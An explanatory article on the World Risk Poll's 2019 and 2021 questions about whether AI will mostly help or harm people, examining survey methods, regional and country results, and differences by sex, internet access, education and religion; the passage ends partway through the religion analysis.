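# How views of AI differ between countries and groups in the World Risk Poll

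## What the poll asked and how it was carried out

The World Risk Poll is an international survey of the dangers people worry about and the harm they have suffered. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a London safety charity, commissions the poll, and the American polling company Gallup carries it out every two years. In 2019 and 2021, Gallup's interviewers also asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years (the AI question).

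The last of those interviews took place in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Opinions may have changed a good deal since then.

### The four waves

Gallup asks the poll's questions in a module of about ten minutes within its World Poll, a longer survey it has run across most of the world since 2005. The four rounds so far, called waves, add up to 570,475 interviews, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Data* page, where anyone can download the answers. The Foundation dates its recent reports by year of publication, so the 2024 and 2026 reports draw on interviews from 2023 and 2025 respectively.

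The interview counts below come from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). Details of the earlier waves come from the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report Methodology* (2024) and its 2021 methodology (2022). "Survey mode" means whether an interview takes place face to face, by telephone or on the web.

| Wave | Interviews | Countries and territories | Survey mode | AI question |
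|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 154,195 | 142 | Face to face or telephone | Yes, in a list of three technologies |
| 2021 | 125,911 | 121 | Face to face in 52, telephone in 69 | Yes, on its own |
| 2023 | 146,910 | 142 | Face to face or telephone; web in China | No |
| 2025 | 143,459 | 140 | Face to face in 93, telephone in 46, web in China | No |

The last column is based mainly on Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025), which lists the questions for each wave. Neither the 2023 list nor the 2025 list includes a question on AI. However, in a note beside the 2019 AI question, the Foundation wrote that it had repeated the question in both 2021 and 2023. This is probably a mistake, because a similar note beside a 2021 question on internet use also refers to 2023, and that question isn't in the 2023 list either.

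Other documents are consistent with this interpretation. *The World Risk Poll*, by Gardner, Vaughan and Hey of the Foundation's staff, describes the question document as complete for every edition and says the new material for 2025 covers climate change, severe weather and disaster warnings. The Foundation's 2026 methodology lists AI among the subjects added in previous waves. The poll therefore measured opinion on AI twice, two years apart, and has not done so since. Gallup has since returned to the subject with different questions in its own 2026 World Poll, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

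### The wording of the AI question

In 2021, interviewers told respondents that there are now "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", and that people often call these artificial intelligence. The interviewers then asked whether AI would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years".

The questionnaire in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), the report on the AI results, has six codes for the answer:

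- mostly help;
- mostly harm;
- don't have an opinion;
- neither;
- don't know;
- refused.

The last three are in brackets, which usually means that interviewers recorded these answers but did not offer them. The no-view answers are "don't have an opinion", "don't know" and refusals.

It is less clear how strongly interviewers invited people to give no opinion. In the 2021 report, the question ends with an instruction to say so if you have no opinion. In the later question document, that sentence is part of a prompt for respondents who ask what the phrase about thinking machines means. This matters because more people decline to choose when an interviewer tells them they can.

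Respondents who asked for an explanation were told only to go by their own understanding of the issue. The Foundation warns in its report that this understanding may vary widely, and that the broad definition left room for many interpretations. The definition also leans towards robots, whereas the report's introduction describes AI as software and gives examples that respondents did not hear, including phone assistants, medical diagnosis and climate models.

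Gallup knew before the first wave that the AI question was difficult. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019) describes how Gallup tested the draft questionnaire in eight countries, first in 90 long interviews about how people understood each question and then in 90 trial runs. Some of the less educated respondents in the trial runs struggled with the concepts of genetically modified food, self-driving vehicles and AI. With 10 or 20 people in each country, the tests were too small to measure the size of the problem. A "mostly harm" answer from someone with little schooling may therefore be a considered judgement, or it may be a reaction to the idea of a robot that makes its own decisions.

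The wording and context of the AI question changed between the waves. In 2019, AI was one item in a list with genetically modified food and nuclear power, and its description did not include the words "on their own". In 2021, AI had a separate question, directly after one about whether respondents would feel safe in a car without a human driver. Worldwide, 65% said they would not. Some of them may still have been thinking of that car when they answered the question about AI.

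The question is also about people in the respondent's country, not the respondent, so someone who expects to gain from AI can consistently answer that it will mostly harm people there. "Mostly" refers to the balance of benefits and harms, so someone who expects large benefits and slightly larger harms gives the same answer as someone who expects only harm.

### The worldwide answers

In 2021, 39% of people worldwide said that AI would mostly help and 28% that it would mostly harm. Another 30% gave no view (22% had no opinion and 8% did not know or refused to answer), and 2% said neither.

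The results were similar two years earlier. In the countries that Gallup polled in both waves, 40% of people chose "mostly help" in 2019 and 30% chose "mostly harm". *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a research paper on public attitudes to AI, gives 41% and 30% for the 2019 wave. Its "mostly help" figure is probably one point higher because it covers more countries.

Falls of one and two points are too small to count as a trend here, because the question's wording and context had changed, as had the survey mode in many countries. The safest reading is that worldwide opinion stayed about the same, as far as this question could measure it.

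### How Gallup chose people to interview

Gallup aims to represent everyone aged 15 and over in a country, except those in the armed forces or in institutions. It interviews about 1,000 people in most countries, but in 2021 it interviewed 3,500 in China, 3,000 in India and about 500 each in Iceland and Jamaica.

For face-to-face interviews, Gallup picks 100 to 125 small areas, giving larger places a greater chance of selection where population figures are available. A supervisor chooses a starting address in each area. The interviewer turns right from there and tries every third household, and a computer then picks one member of the household at random. Interviewers complete eight or ten interviews in each area. For telephone interviews, Gallup samples mobile numbers and, where enough people still have them, landlines.

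In Mali, Gallup left areas with 23% of the population out of the sample, mainly because of insecurity. In Cameroon, it left out areas with 20%. But the countries in the 2021 wave were home to about 94% of the world's people aged 15 and over.

The Covid-19 pandemic also changed how people were interviewed in the 2021 wave. Of the 119 countries in both of the first two waves, 36 moved from face-to-face interviews in 2019 to telephone interviews in 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation acknowledges that some people in those countries became much harder to reach, and says that sampling and weighting generally help with the problem. China, which has the greatest influence on the worldwide figures, was one of the countries that switched. Anyone with the public data could make a rough check of the switch's effect by comparing the trend in the 36 countries with the trend in the other 83.

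Response rates varied widely between regions. In 2021 the median was 4% in Northern and Western Europe, where Gallup telephoned people in all 16 countries. It was 67% in Eastern Africa, where interviewers visited people's homes in six of the seven countries, and 86% in the two countries of Southern Africa. The gap was similar in the 2025 wave, which had no AI question, with medians of 3% in Northern and Western Europe and 72% in Eastern Africa. China had no response rate in 2025 because Gallup used a web panel of people who had signed themselves up.

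A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. The AI question was one item in a long interview on many subjects, so few people can have refused because of their views on AI. But people who agree to a long telephone survey may be more trusting, or more at ease with technology, than people who hang up. Gallup's weights correct for sex, age and, where the figures are good enough, education or social position, but they cannot correct for trust. Because interview method and response rate vary so closely with region, part of any gap between Europe and Africa could come from the way Gallup reached people.

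### Weights and worldwide figures

Gallup uses two kinds of weight. The national weight makes each country's sample match its population. The projection weight then makes each country count in regional and worldwide figures in proportion to its population aged 15 and over. If Gallup interviews 1,000 people in each country, a respondent stands for 50,000 people where that population is 50 million, and for 500 where it is half a million.

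The 39% is therefore an estimate of the share of people, not an average of countries, and China and India weigh heavily in it. The figure is lower without China, as a comparison in the 2021 report shows. Lloyd's Register Foundation compared people who had experienced discrimination with people who had not, and left out China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because Gallup could not ask about discrimination there. In the remaining 118 countries, 35% of those who had experienced discrimination said AI would help and 35% said it would harm. Among those who had not, 33% said help and 32% said harm.

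Together, these two groups make up nearly everyone in those countries. Without the three missing countries, then, the worldwide lead of "mostly help" shrinks from 11 points to about one point or none. China must account for most of the difference, since it has by far the largest population of the three and a very favourable view of AI. More of the world did expect help than harm, but that result depends on China.

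### Sampling error

A sample of 1,000 people gives only an estimate. For a share near 50%, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about ±3.1 percentage points.

This holds for a simple random sample. Face-to-face interviews come in clusters, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one village carry less information than ten spread across the country. The design effect expresses this loss. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives an example with clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours' answers:

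1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

The margin grows by the square root of that number, about 1.38, which takes ±3.1 points to about ±4.3.

Weighting widens the margin further. For Kenya in 2021 the Foundation published a margin of ±3.7 points, which allows for weighting but not for clustering. If the correlation of 0.1 applied there too, the margin would be about ±5. The actual correlation for the AI question may be higher or lower, but either way the published margins are too narrow for countries with face-to-face interviews. Margins for groups within a country are wider. For a group of 400 people, the margin is ±4.9 points before any design effect.

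### Three ways to sum up the answers

Three measures reduce the answers to a single number, and each of them leaves something out.

**The net score** is the percentage saying "mostly help" minus the percentage saying "mostly harm". For the world in 2021 it was 39 − 28 = +11. It doesn't show how many people took a side. A country with 50% for help and 39% for harm scores +11, the same as one with 20% and 9%, where most people gave no view. The net score is also less precise than the two percentages used to calculate it. For a country with 1,000 interviews and answers like the worldwide ones, its margin of error is about ±5 points in a simple random sample and about ±7 with a design effect of 1.9. A gap of a few points between two countries' net scores can therefore easily be due to chance.

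**The help-to-harm ratio** is the first percentage divided by the second, here 39 / 28, or about 1.4. It also leaves out the no-view answers, so 60% against 30% and 20% against 10% both give 2. When few people expect harm, a small change in their share moves the ratio a lot. At 60% against 12% the ratio is 5, and a rise of two percentage points in the share expecting harm lowers it to 4.3. At 40% against 36%, the same rise lowers it only from 1.11 to 1.05. Very high ratios are therefore less exact, and less impressive, than they look.

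**The share among those who chose** is the percentage who answered "mostly help" out of everyone who answered either "mostly help" or "mostly harm". For the world it was 39 / 67, or 58%. It contains the same information as the ratio but stays between 0 and 100, so it is steadier and easier to compare. It can mislead, because 58% sounds like most of the world when only 39% of people said that AI would mostly help. It is useful for separating a group's leaning from its readiness to give a view, provided that the share of no-view answers is reported with it.

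## Differences between regions and countries

In 2021, people in Eastern Asia were more than four times as likely to expect help from AI as harm, while people in Eastern Africa were more than twice as likely to expect harm as help. Most other regions were much closer to an even split.

### The 15 regions in 2021

The percentages and ratios below come from Lloyd's Register Foundation's report on the 2021 answers. "Did not choose" covers people who gave no view and the few who said neither. The last column is the share among those who chose, calculated from the rounded percentages.

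| Region | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Did not choose (%) | Help-to-harm ratio | Share among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57 | 13 | 30 | 4.4 | 81 |
| Northern/Western Europe | 48 | 27 | 25 | 1.8 | 64 |
| Southern Europe | 44 | 35 | 21 | 1.3 | 56 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43 | 26 | 31 | 1.7 | 62 |
| Eastern Europe | 38 | 27 | 35 | 1.4 | 58 |
| Northern America | 33 | 34 | 33 | 1.0 | 49 |
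| Central Asia | 33 | 28 | 39 | 1.2 | 54 |
| Southeastern Asia | 33 | 27 | 40 | 1.2 | 55 |
| Middle East | 32 | 32 | 36 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 36 | 33 | 0.9 | 46 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 34 | 36 | 0.9 | 47 |
| Central/Western Africa | 30 | 37 | 33 | 0.8 | 45 |
| Southern Africa | 24 | 37 | 39 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Northern Africa | 23 | 33 | 44 | 0.7 | 41 |
| Eastern Africa | 22 | 51 | 27 | 0.4 | 30 |

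Among those who chose, the share is 81% in Eastern Asia (57 / (57 + 13)), 47% in Latin America and the Caribbean (30 / 64), and 30% in Eastern Africa (22 / 73).

Regions with similar shares of people expecting harm from AI can differ in their overall views of it. In Southern Europe, 35% expected harm, compared with 33% in Northern Africa, but the share expecting help was nearly twice as high in Southern Europe. Northern Africans were also the least willing to choose between help and harm.

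These figures mostly reflect the largest countries in each region, because the projection weight gives countries with more people more influence. Gallup polled only South Africa and Namibia in Southern Africa, so that row is close to South Africa's own result. China has a similar influence on the figure for Eastern Asia, and the United States on the figure for Northern America.

In five poorer regions, Southern Asia and all four African regions, more people expected AI to harm than to help. Lloyd's Register Foundation's press release, *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, overstated this by referring to "clear majorities" expecting harm in these regions. Only Eastern Africa had a majority, and it was narrow, at 51%. In the other four regions, the figure was between 33% and 37%.

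Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* has a similar problem. It lists Central/Western Africa, Northern Africa, Eastern Africa and Southern Asia as the regions where worry about harm was highest, but Northern Africa's 33% was lower than the figures for Southern Europe, Northern America and Latin America.

### The most positive and most negative countries

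The Foundation lists the ten countries with the highest net scores in 2021.

| Country | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Net score | No view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70 | 15 | +55 | 14 |
| Japan | 62 | 13 | +49 | 20 |
| Finland | 67 | 19 | +48 | 14 |
| Sweden | 58 | 14 | +44 | 28 |
| China | 56 | 13 | +43 | 28 |
| Germany | 59 | 20 | +39 | 11 |
| Norway | 56 | 18 | +38 | 26 |
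| Estonia | 57 | 20 | +37 | 20 |
| Denmark | 54 | 18 | +36 | 27 |
| Iceland | 48 | 14 | +34 | 36 |

Three of the ten countries are in Eastern Asia and the other seven are in northern Europe. Their exact order is uncertain. For example, South Korea leads Japan by six points, but the margin of error on that gap is about ±6 points even for simple random samples.

The order of countries also depends on the measure. By the ratio of people who expected help to those who expected harm, Japan (4.8) ranks just ahead of South Korea (4.7), and Finland drops from third to fifth. Iceland is on the list because so few Icelanders expected harm, even though fewer than half expected help.

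The Foundation published no matching table for the most negative countries, but it names three in Eastern Africa where most people expected harm: Tanzania (62%), Kenya (57%) and Uganda (57%). No more than 25% in any of them expected help, so among people who chose either help or harm, at most about 30% chose help. Kenya's result would still be a majority with a margin of error of ±5 points. Across the region, 51% expected harm, so people in the other four countries (Mauritius, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe) must have been less likely to expect it on average.

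Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Will AI help or harm us?* (2023) is a graphic that ranks all 121 countries by the ratio of "help" to "harm" answers. The 2021 report gives no national totals for Latin America, and the near-even regional result could hide large differences among the 18 countries there.

The Foundation also sponsored Visual Capitalist's article *World Risk Poll*, which lists ratios of 4.5 for China and 0.9 for the United States. Dividing the rounded percentages for China gives 4.3, so rounding alone can noticeably change a high ratio.

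### How the 2019 answers compare

The regional pattern was quite different two years earlier. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) analysed the 2019 wave, the poll's first, for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*. They grouped the countries into nine regions and weighted each country by population. Their figures for Latin America, Northern America and Eastern Asia match those in the full report on that wave (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019).

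The table below gives ranges for Europe and Africa in 2021 because the Foundation divides Europe into three regions and Africa into four.

| Region | Help 2019 (%) | Help 2021 (%) | Harm 2019 (%) | Harm 2021 (%) | Share among those who chose, 2019 (%) | Share among those who chose, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26 | 30 | 49 | 34 | 35 | 47 |
| Northern America | 41 | 33 | 47 | 34 | 47 | 49 |
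| Europe | 38 | 38–48 | 43 | 27–35 | 47 | 56–64 |
| Central Asia | 36 | 33 | 34 | 28 | 51 | 54 |
| Middle East | 38 | 32 | 33 | 32 | 54 | 50 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 48 | 46 |
| Africa | 41 | 22–30 | 31 | 33–51 | 57 | 30–45 |
| Southeastern Asia | 37 | 33 | 25 | 27 | 60 | 55 |
| Eastern Asia | 59 | 57 | 11 | 13 | 84 | 81 |

Neudert and colleagues conclude that people in South and East Asia were much more likely to see AI as beneficial. Their figures support this only for East Asia, since South Asians were almost evenly split.

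The share of people expecting harm from AI fell by 13 to 15 points in Latin America and Northern America. It also fell in Europe but rose in Africa. The worldwide figure hardly moved, partly because these changes offset each other and partly because more than half of the world's people live in Eastern, Southern and Southeastern Asia, where the shares answering "mostly help" and "mostly harm" each changed by no more than four points.

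### Why the regional figures changed

The answer options do not explain the change, because the Foundation's list of questions has the same six answer codes for both waves. Neudert and colleagues report between 12% and 21% of people under "neither", depending on the region, compared with 2% worldwide in 2021, so they probably included "don't have an opinion" in that category. This does not affect the comparison, because both analyses give "mostly help" and "mostly harm" as percentages of everyone interviewed.

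People's willingness to choose explains much of the change in Northern America. There, 88% chose help or harm in 2019 and only 67% in 2021. If both sides had shrunk in the same proportion, the 2021 figures would have been:

- help: 41 × 67 / 88 = 31%;
- harm: 47 × 67 / 88 = 36%.

The actual figures were 33% and 34%, a difference small enough to be sampling error. Many more Northern Americans declined to take a side, but the balance of opinion among the rest stayed about the same. It is unclear why more people declined, since the published question in both waves invited people to say if they had no opinion.

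The same calculation does not work for Latin America, where it predicts 22% for help and 42% for harm. The actual figures were 30% and 34%, so the balance of opinion changed there as well. The balance also changed in Europe, where all three regions were more favourable than Europe as a whole had been in 2019, and in Africa, where all four regions were less favourable than the continent had been.

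A switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews cannot explain all of this. The Foundation says that Gallup normally telephones people in Northern America and Western Europe, so it probably didn't change its method there. In Eastern Africa, Gallup still interviewed people mostly face to face in 2021. The switch may matter more in Latin America, where Gallup usually interviews people face to face but may have changed to the telephone in some countries.

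The set of countries changed too. Twenty-three countries from the 2019 wave were absent in 2021, including Ethiopia, Malawi, Rwanda, Niger and Chad. This makes the African figures hard to compare, but it is unlikely to account for the whole fall in optimism. Suppose that the missing countries had a quarter of the African population polled in 2019, and that 30% of people elsewhere in Africa expected help, the highest figure for any African region in 2021. To bring the 2019 average up to 41%, the share in the missing countries would have to be:

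(41 − 0.75 × 30) / 0.25 = 74%.

That is higher than in South Korea. If the missing countries had a third of the population, the figure would still be 63%.

The other items in the 2019 list may also have influenced the answers about AI. One was genetically modified food, which the Foundation found that people in most regions expected to do more harm than good, including 74% in Eastern Europe. Eastern Africa was the only region where more people expected it to help (43%) than harm (35%). If these feelings carried over to AI, they would have made the 2019 answers more negative in Europe and the Americas and more positive in Eastern Africa. That fits how the answers changed once AI had its own question, except in Eastern Asia, where people also took a negative view of genetically modified food but their answers about AI barely changed. An experiment that gave each version of the question to a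 random half of respondents could show whether the other items had this effect.

Opinion may also have changed during the pandemic. The two waves used different versions of the question, so the published figures cannot be used to separate a real change in opinion from an effect of the question, or to establish a trend.

### Do people in leading countries expect to gain?

The Foundation's main explanation for the 2021 pattern is economic. In its view, people in countries that lead in a technology tend to welcome it because they gain most from the growth and wealth it creates. Countries that adopt it late are only "customers", and people there may feel that the disruption outweighs the benefits. The Foundation adds that in places where fewer people have education beyond secondary school, many may fear losing their jobs to automation.

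The Foundation attributes the first part of this argument to prior research without naming any. Its only reference, given for the sentence about jobs, is a 2018 Pew Research Center study by Richard Wike and Bruce Stokes, *In advanced and emerging economies alike, worries about job automation*. The title fits the claim that people in emerging economies worry about automation, but a worry shared with advanced economies does not explain why their views of AI differ.

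Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* found that majorities in most of the Asian publics it surveyed saw AI as a good thing for society. This agrees with the World Risk Poll's results for Eastern Asia, but it is not evidence that technological leadership explains those results.

The list of the ten most positive countries partly supports the explanation. It includes China, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which were also among the ten countries with the most private investment in AI between 2013 and 2021. The United States is the main exception. It and China led the world in that investment, but only 32% of Americans expected AI to help and 34% expected harm. The Foundation suggests that religion may be part of the reason.

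Iceland and Estonia also fit the explanation poorly, but for the opposite reason. Both are in the top ten, even though they are small countries that presumably buy most of their AI from elsewhere. The Foundation notes that Norway, Denmark and Sweden aspire to lead in AI, but many governments have that ambition, so it does little to distinguish these countries from others.

The method is also flawed because the Foundation started from the countries with the most favourable opinions and then pointed out that several were leaders in AI. A fairer test would rank countries by investment or research first and then look at opinion. The United States would rank at or near the top, and opinion there was evenly split.

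### Country income and trust in scientists

Country income is another possible explanation. In 2021, the Foundation found that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries expected harm, compared with 28% worldwide. The Foundation suggests that people in some countries may see AI as a way of reinforcing existing bias and unequal power. The poll did not include a question about people's reasons, so its data cannot confirm this.

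The comparison with the worldwide figure also exaggerates the link with income, because China lowers that figure. The 35% in low-income countries is the same as in Southern Europe and almost the same as in Northern America. In 2019, 44% of people in high-income countries and 45% in low-income countries expected AI to help, so income had hardly any link with optimism. The Foundation wrote at the time that views of AI were less clearly linked to a country's wealth than views of genetically modified food or nuclear power. An explanation based on income therefore has to account for why the pattern appeared only in the second wave.

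The Foundation's 2019 report instead emphasised trust in scientists. It compared the share of people in each country who expected harm from AI with the country's score on a trust index from the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor survey. People were more likely to expect harm in countries where trust was lower. The Foundation calls this relationship strong but gives no correlation for it. General confidence in science could explain some of the differences that the Foundation later attributed to leadership in AI, and the two could also overlap.

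### Internet use

In the press release on the 2021 results, the Foundation calls exposure to digital technology "a key factor" in views of AI. The table below compares each region's views of AI with the percentage of its people who had used the internet in the previous 30 days.

| Region | Used the internet (%) | Share among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Central/Western Africa | 27 | 45 |
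| Eastern Africa | 29 | 30 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 46 |
| Northern Africa | 55 | 41 |
| Central Asia | 63 | 54 |
| Southern Africa | 66 | 39 |
| Southeastern Asia | 70 | 55 |
| Eastern Asia | 73 | 81 |
| Middle East | 80 | 50 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 80 | 47 |
| Europe (three regions), Australia and New Zealand, Northern America | 88–93 | 49–64 |

Regions with more internet users tend to view AI more favourably. The correlation is moderate, at about 0.56, and is based on only 15 regions. Differences in internet use are associated with roughly a third of the variation in opinion (0.56² = 0.31).

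The exceptions are large. Southern Asia and Eastern Africa had almost the same level of internet use, but the share among those who chose was 46% in one and 30% in the other. Latin America had more internet users than Eastern Asia, but was close to evenly split in its opinion. Opinion was also evenly split in Northern America, which had one of the highest levels of internet use in the world.

### Why a pattern across countries does not explain individual views

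Even a perfect correlation between countries would not show that using the internet makes a person more favourable to AI. Countries with many internet users also tend to be richer and to have more schooling, and they may differ in their news media, religion and trust in scientists, any of which could affect opinion. Neudert and colleagues say that explaining the differences would take further research, and that the causes could lie in technology or in cultural and social institutions.

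A pattern between countries can also exist when there is no such pattern between the people inside them. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring one from the other the ecological fallacy. Take two imaginary countries with equal populations:

- in country A, 80% of people use the internet, and 50% of users and 50% of non-users expect AI to help;
- in country B, 30% use the internet, and 30% of users and 30% of non-users expect AI to help.

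Within each country, internet use makes no difference to people's opinion of AI. But the country with more internet users is also more favourable to AI, so someone comparing only the national figures would see an apparent link between internet use and opinion.

The same thing can happen when researchers combine individual answers from many countries. In this example, the share of all internet users who expect help is:

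(0.8 × 50 + 0.3 × 30) / (0.8 + 0.3) = 45%.

Among all non-users it is:

(0.2 × 50 + 0.7 × 30) / (0.2 + 0.7) = 34%.

The gap of about ten points arises only because more of the users live in country A. A worldwide gap between two groups may therefore partly reflect where their members live, and comparing people within the same country shows how much.

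## Differences between groups of people

The widest gaps in the 2021 answers were by religion and internet access. People who said religion was not an important part of their daily lives were 16 percentage points more likely to expect AI to help than people who said it was. The gap between people with and without internet access was also 16 points. Men were 7 points more likely than women to expect help. Having experienced discrimination made little difference worldwide, but a considerable one in some countries.

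The figures below come from Lloyd's Register Foundation's report on the 2021 answers, except for the last column, which is calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Group | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | No view (%) | Share among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42 | 27 | 28 | 61 |
| Women | 35 | 29 | 33 | 55 |
| Internet access | 44 | 26 | 27 | 63 |
| No internet access | 28 | 32 | 38 | 47 |
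| Religion not important | 48 | 21 | 27 | 70 |
| Religion important | 32 | 34 | 33 | 48 |
| Experienced discrimination | 35 | 35 | 27 | 50 |
| No experience of discrimination | 33 | 32 | 32 | 51 |

The last two rows leave out China, which is why both of their "help" figures are below the worldwide 39%.

### Opinion and willingness to choose

Some groups were less likely to expect help partly because more of their members gave no view. A short calculation separates the two effects. Among women, 64% chose either help or harm. If they had leaned towards help as strongly as the men who chose, the share of all women expecting help would have been:

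0.64 × 61 = 39%.

The actual figure was 35%, so about three points of the seven-point gap come from women's greater reluctance to choose, and about four from a difference of opinion.

The gap in "mostly help" answers is 16 points for both internet access and religion. Reluctance to choose accounts for about 6 of those points for internet access but only about 2 for religion, so religion divides opinion more sharply.

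### Men and women

The gap between men and women can be much wider within a single country. In Denmark, 63% of men and 46% of women expected AI to help, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's data sheet. But 32% of Danish women said they had no opinion, compared with 20% of men, and reluctance to choose accounts for about 10 points of the 17-point gap. Similar shares of men (16%) and women (20%) expected harm.

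The Foundation does not explain the gap, and internet use can account for little of it. Worldwide, 66% of men and 59% of women had used the internet in the previous 30 days. Even if going online raised the share expecting help by the full 16 points, the 7-point difference in use would produce a gap of only about one point (0.07 × 16).

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, tested more of the possible causes. They used a Pew Research Center telephone survey, conducted in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020, that asked whether AI had been good or bad for society. Their regression compared people who lived in the same economy and were similar in age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions and views of science. Men were still about 8 points more likely than women to say AI had been good. Rice and Wu left out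 people who gave no clear answer, so the closest World Risk Poll figure is the six-point gap among people who chose a side.

Rice and Wu analysed each of the 20 economies separately and found that the link was statistically significant in 13. In India, there was practically no difference between men and women.

American studies have also found differences between men's and women's views of AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that sex was the only personal characteristic consistently related to four measures of opinion on AI, and Pew Research Center later found that 22% of American men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on their country. However, Ipsos' *New Global Poll*, an online survey of 27 countries in 2019, found that attitudes hardly varied by sex, age, income or education. Online surveys leave out people without internet access, so their respondents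 may be more alike than the general population.

### Education, income and age

People with more education were more optimistic about AI, but the Foundation published few figures on this. Among people with primary schooling or less (up to eight years), 34% expected AI to help. The Foundation gives no total for people with post-secondary education, but 94% of them had used the internet in the previous 30 days, and among those with internet access, 47% of religious people and 64% of non-religious people expected help. The total must therefore lie between about 44% (0.94 × 47) and 64%, at least 10 points above the figure for primary schooling.

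The report on the 2021 answers has no AI figures by age or income quintile, but Our World in Data (2023), a website of global statistics, has grouped the answers by income quintile, four age bands and three levels of education.

In its article on lower incomes, Lloyd's Register Foundation concludes that financial security plays a role in attitudes to AI, but its AI figures compare rich and poor countries rather than rich and poor people. Its figures on personal finances are about data theft, which people can worry about without expecting AI to do harm. Among internet users who found it very difficult to live on their income, 56% were very worried that someone would steal their personal information, compared with 35% of those living comfortably.

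Internet use gives a rough idea of how large the missing gaps by income and age might be. In 2021, 77% of people in the richest fifth of their country had recently been online, against 51% in the poorest fifth. The figures were 71% for people aged 15 to 29 and 46% for those aged 65 and over. If internet access were the only factor, and explained the full 16-point difference between people who had recently been online and those who hadn't, the share expecting AI to help would differ by about four points between the richest and poorest fifths, and by about the same between the two age groups.

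Other surveys disagree about age and income:

- Rice and Wu found almost no link between age and opinion.
- In the United States, GovAI's *Appendix C*, part of a survey report by a research centre on AI policy, shows slightly less support for developing AI among people aged 38 to 72 than among younger adults. Support was slightly higher among people with incomes above $100,000.
- *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* linked higher income to greater concern.

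The 2019 answers by occupation also don't fully fit the idea that better-off people are more optimistic. Neudert and colleagues found that 47% of executives and officials expected AI to help and 36% expected harm. Among construction and manufacturing workers, 35% expected help and 42% harm. Among farmers, fishers and other agricultural workers, 38% expected help and 28% harm. Of those who expected either help or harm, 58% of agricultural workers and 57% of executives and officials expected help.

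Where agricultural workers live might explain this result, because farmers in China, where few people expected harm, count heavily in the worldwide figures. Education and income can't explain it, because agricultural workers usually have less of both than executives.

### Internet access and familiarity

The Foundation attributes the internet gap to familiarity. Many people first encounter AI through assistants such as Siri or Alexa, and using these regularly may make them more comfortable with AI in general. The poll did not include a question about assistants, so internet access serves as a proxy for their use.

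People with internet access also tend to have more education, which could produce the gap by itself. To check this, the Foundation looked at people with the same level of schooling. Among those with primary schooling or less, 34% expected AI to help, rising to 43% among those with internet access. But the 34% includes the people who were online, so this comparison makes the gap look smaller than it is. In this group, 38% had recently used the internet. If the same share had access, the figure for those without it would be:

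(34 − 0.38 × 43) / 0.62 = 28%.

The gap is then about 15 points, almost as wide as in the whole population. Education explains very little of it, at least among people with the least schooling.

Differences between countries are a bigger problem. In Eastern Asia, 55% of people had primary schooling or less, and 73% of all people had recently used the internet. Even if all the better-educated people were online, at least half of those with little schooling must have been online too ((73 − 45) / 55 = 51%). The figure was 17% in Southern Asia and 12% in both Eastern Africa and Central/Western Africa. So even among people with little schooling, comparing those who are online with those who are not partly means comparing China with India and Africa.

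As another check, the table shows the percentage of people who said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver.

| Education | Internet access (%) | No internet access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary or less | 31 | 21 |
| Secondary | 30 | 20 |
| Post-secondary | 35 | 26 |

At every level of education, people with internet access were 9 or 10 points more likely to feel safe. Among people with the same access, secondary schooling made no difference. The wording of the AI question therefore does not explain the internet gap.

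However, the same people answered both questions, so an omitted factor such as wealth or city life could affect both answers. The two questions also produced very different lists of countries. Denmark had the highest share of people who would feel safe, at 45%, but Afghanistan was close behind at 44%. Nepal and Iran were also in the top ten, while no country in Eastern Asia was. Familiarity with digital technology does not easily explain that list.

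People who like new technology also have more reason to go online, which may explain part of the link between internet use and optimism about AI. This is more likely where people can choose whether to connect than where there is no affordable service. Changes over time don't show whether internet use makes people more optimistic. Internet use rose from 54% to 63% between the 2019 and 2021 waves, while the share expecting AI to help went from 40% to 39%. But even if familiarity explained the whole link, nine more points of internet use would raise optimism by only about 1.4 points, too little to detect when the question had also changed. Interviewing the same people before and after they get internet access would be a much better test.

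### Religion

The gap between religious and non-religious people is about as large among people with the same education and internet access as it is in the whole population. Among people with both post-secondary education and internet access, 47% of religious people and 64% of non-religious people expected AI to help, a gap of 17 points.

But country matters here as well, because only 17% of people in Eastern Asia said religion was important in their daily lives. Worldwide, the share was probably about 55%, since that is the mix of the two groups that gives the overall results of 39% for help and 28% for harm. Suppose that Eastern Asia has a quarter of the people whom the poll represents, and that religious and non-religious people there gave the same answers. Non-religious Eastern Asians would then make up 46% of the world's non-religious group (0.25 × 83 / 45). Without Eastern Asia, the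 figures for the rest of the world would be roughly:

- not religious: (48 − 0.46 × 57) / 0.54 = 40%;
- religious: (32 − 0.08 × 57) / 0.92 = 30%.

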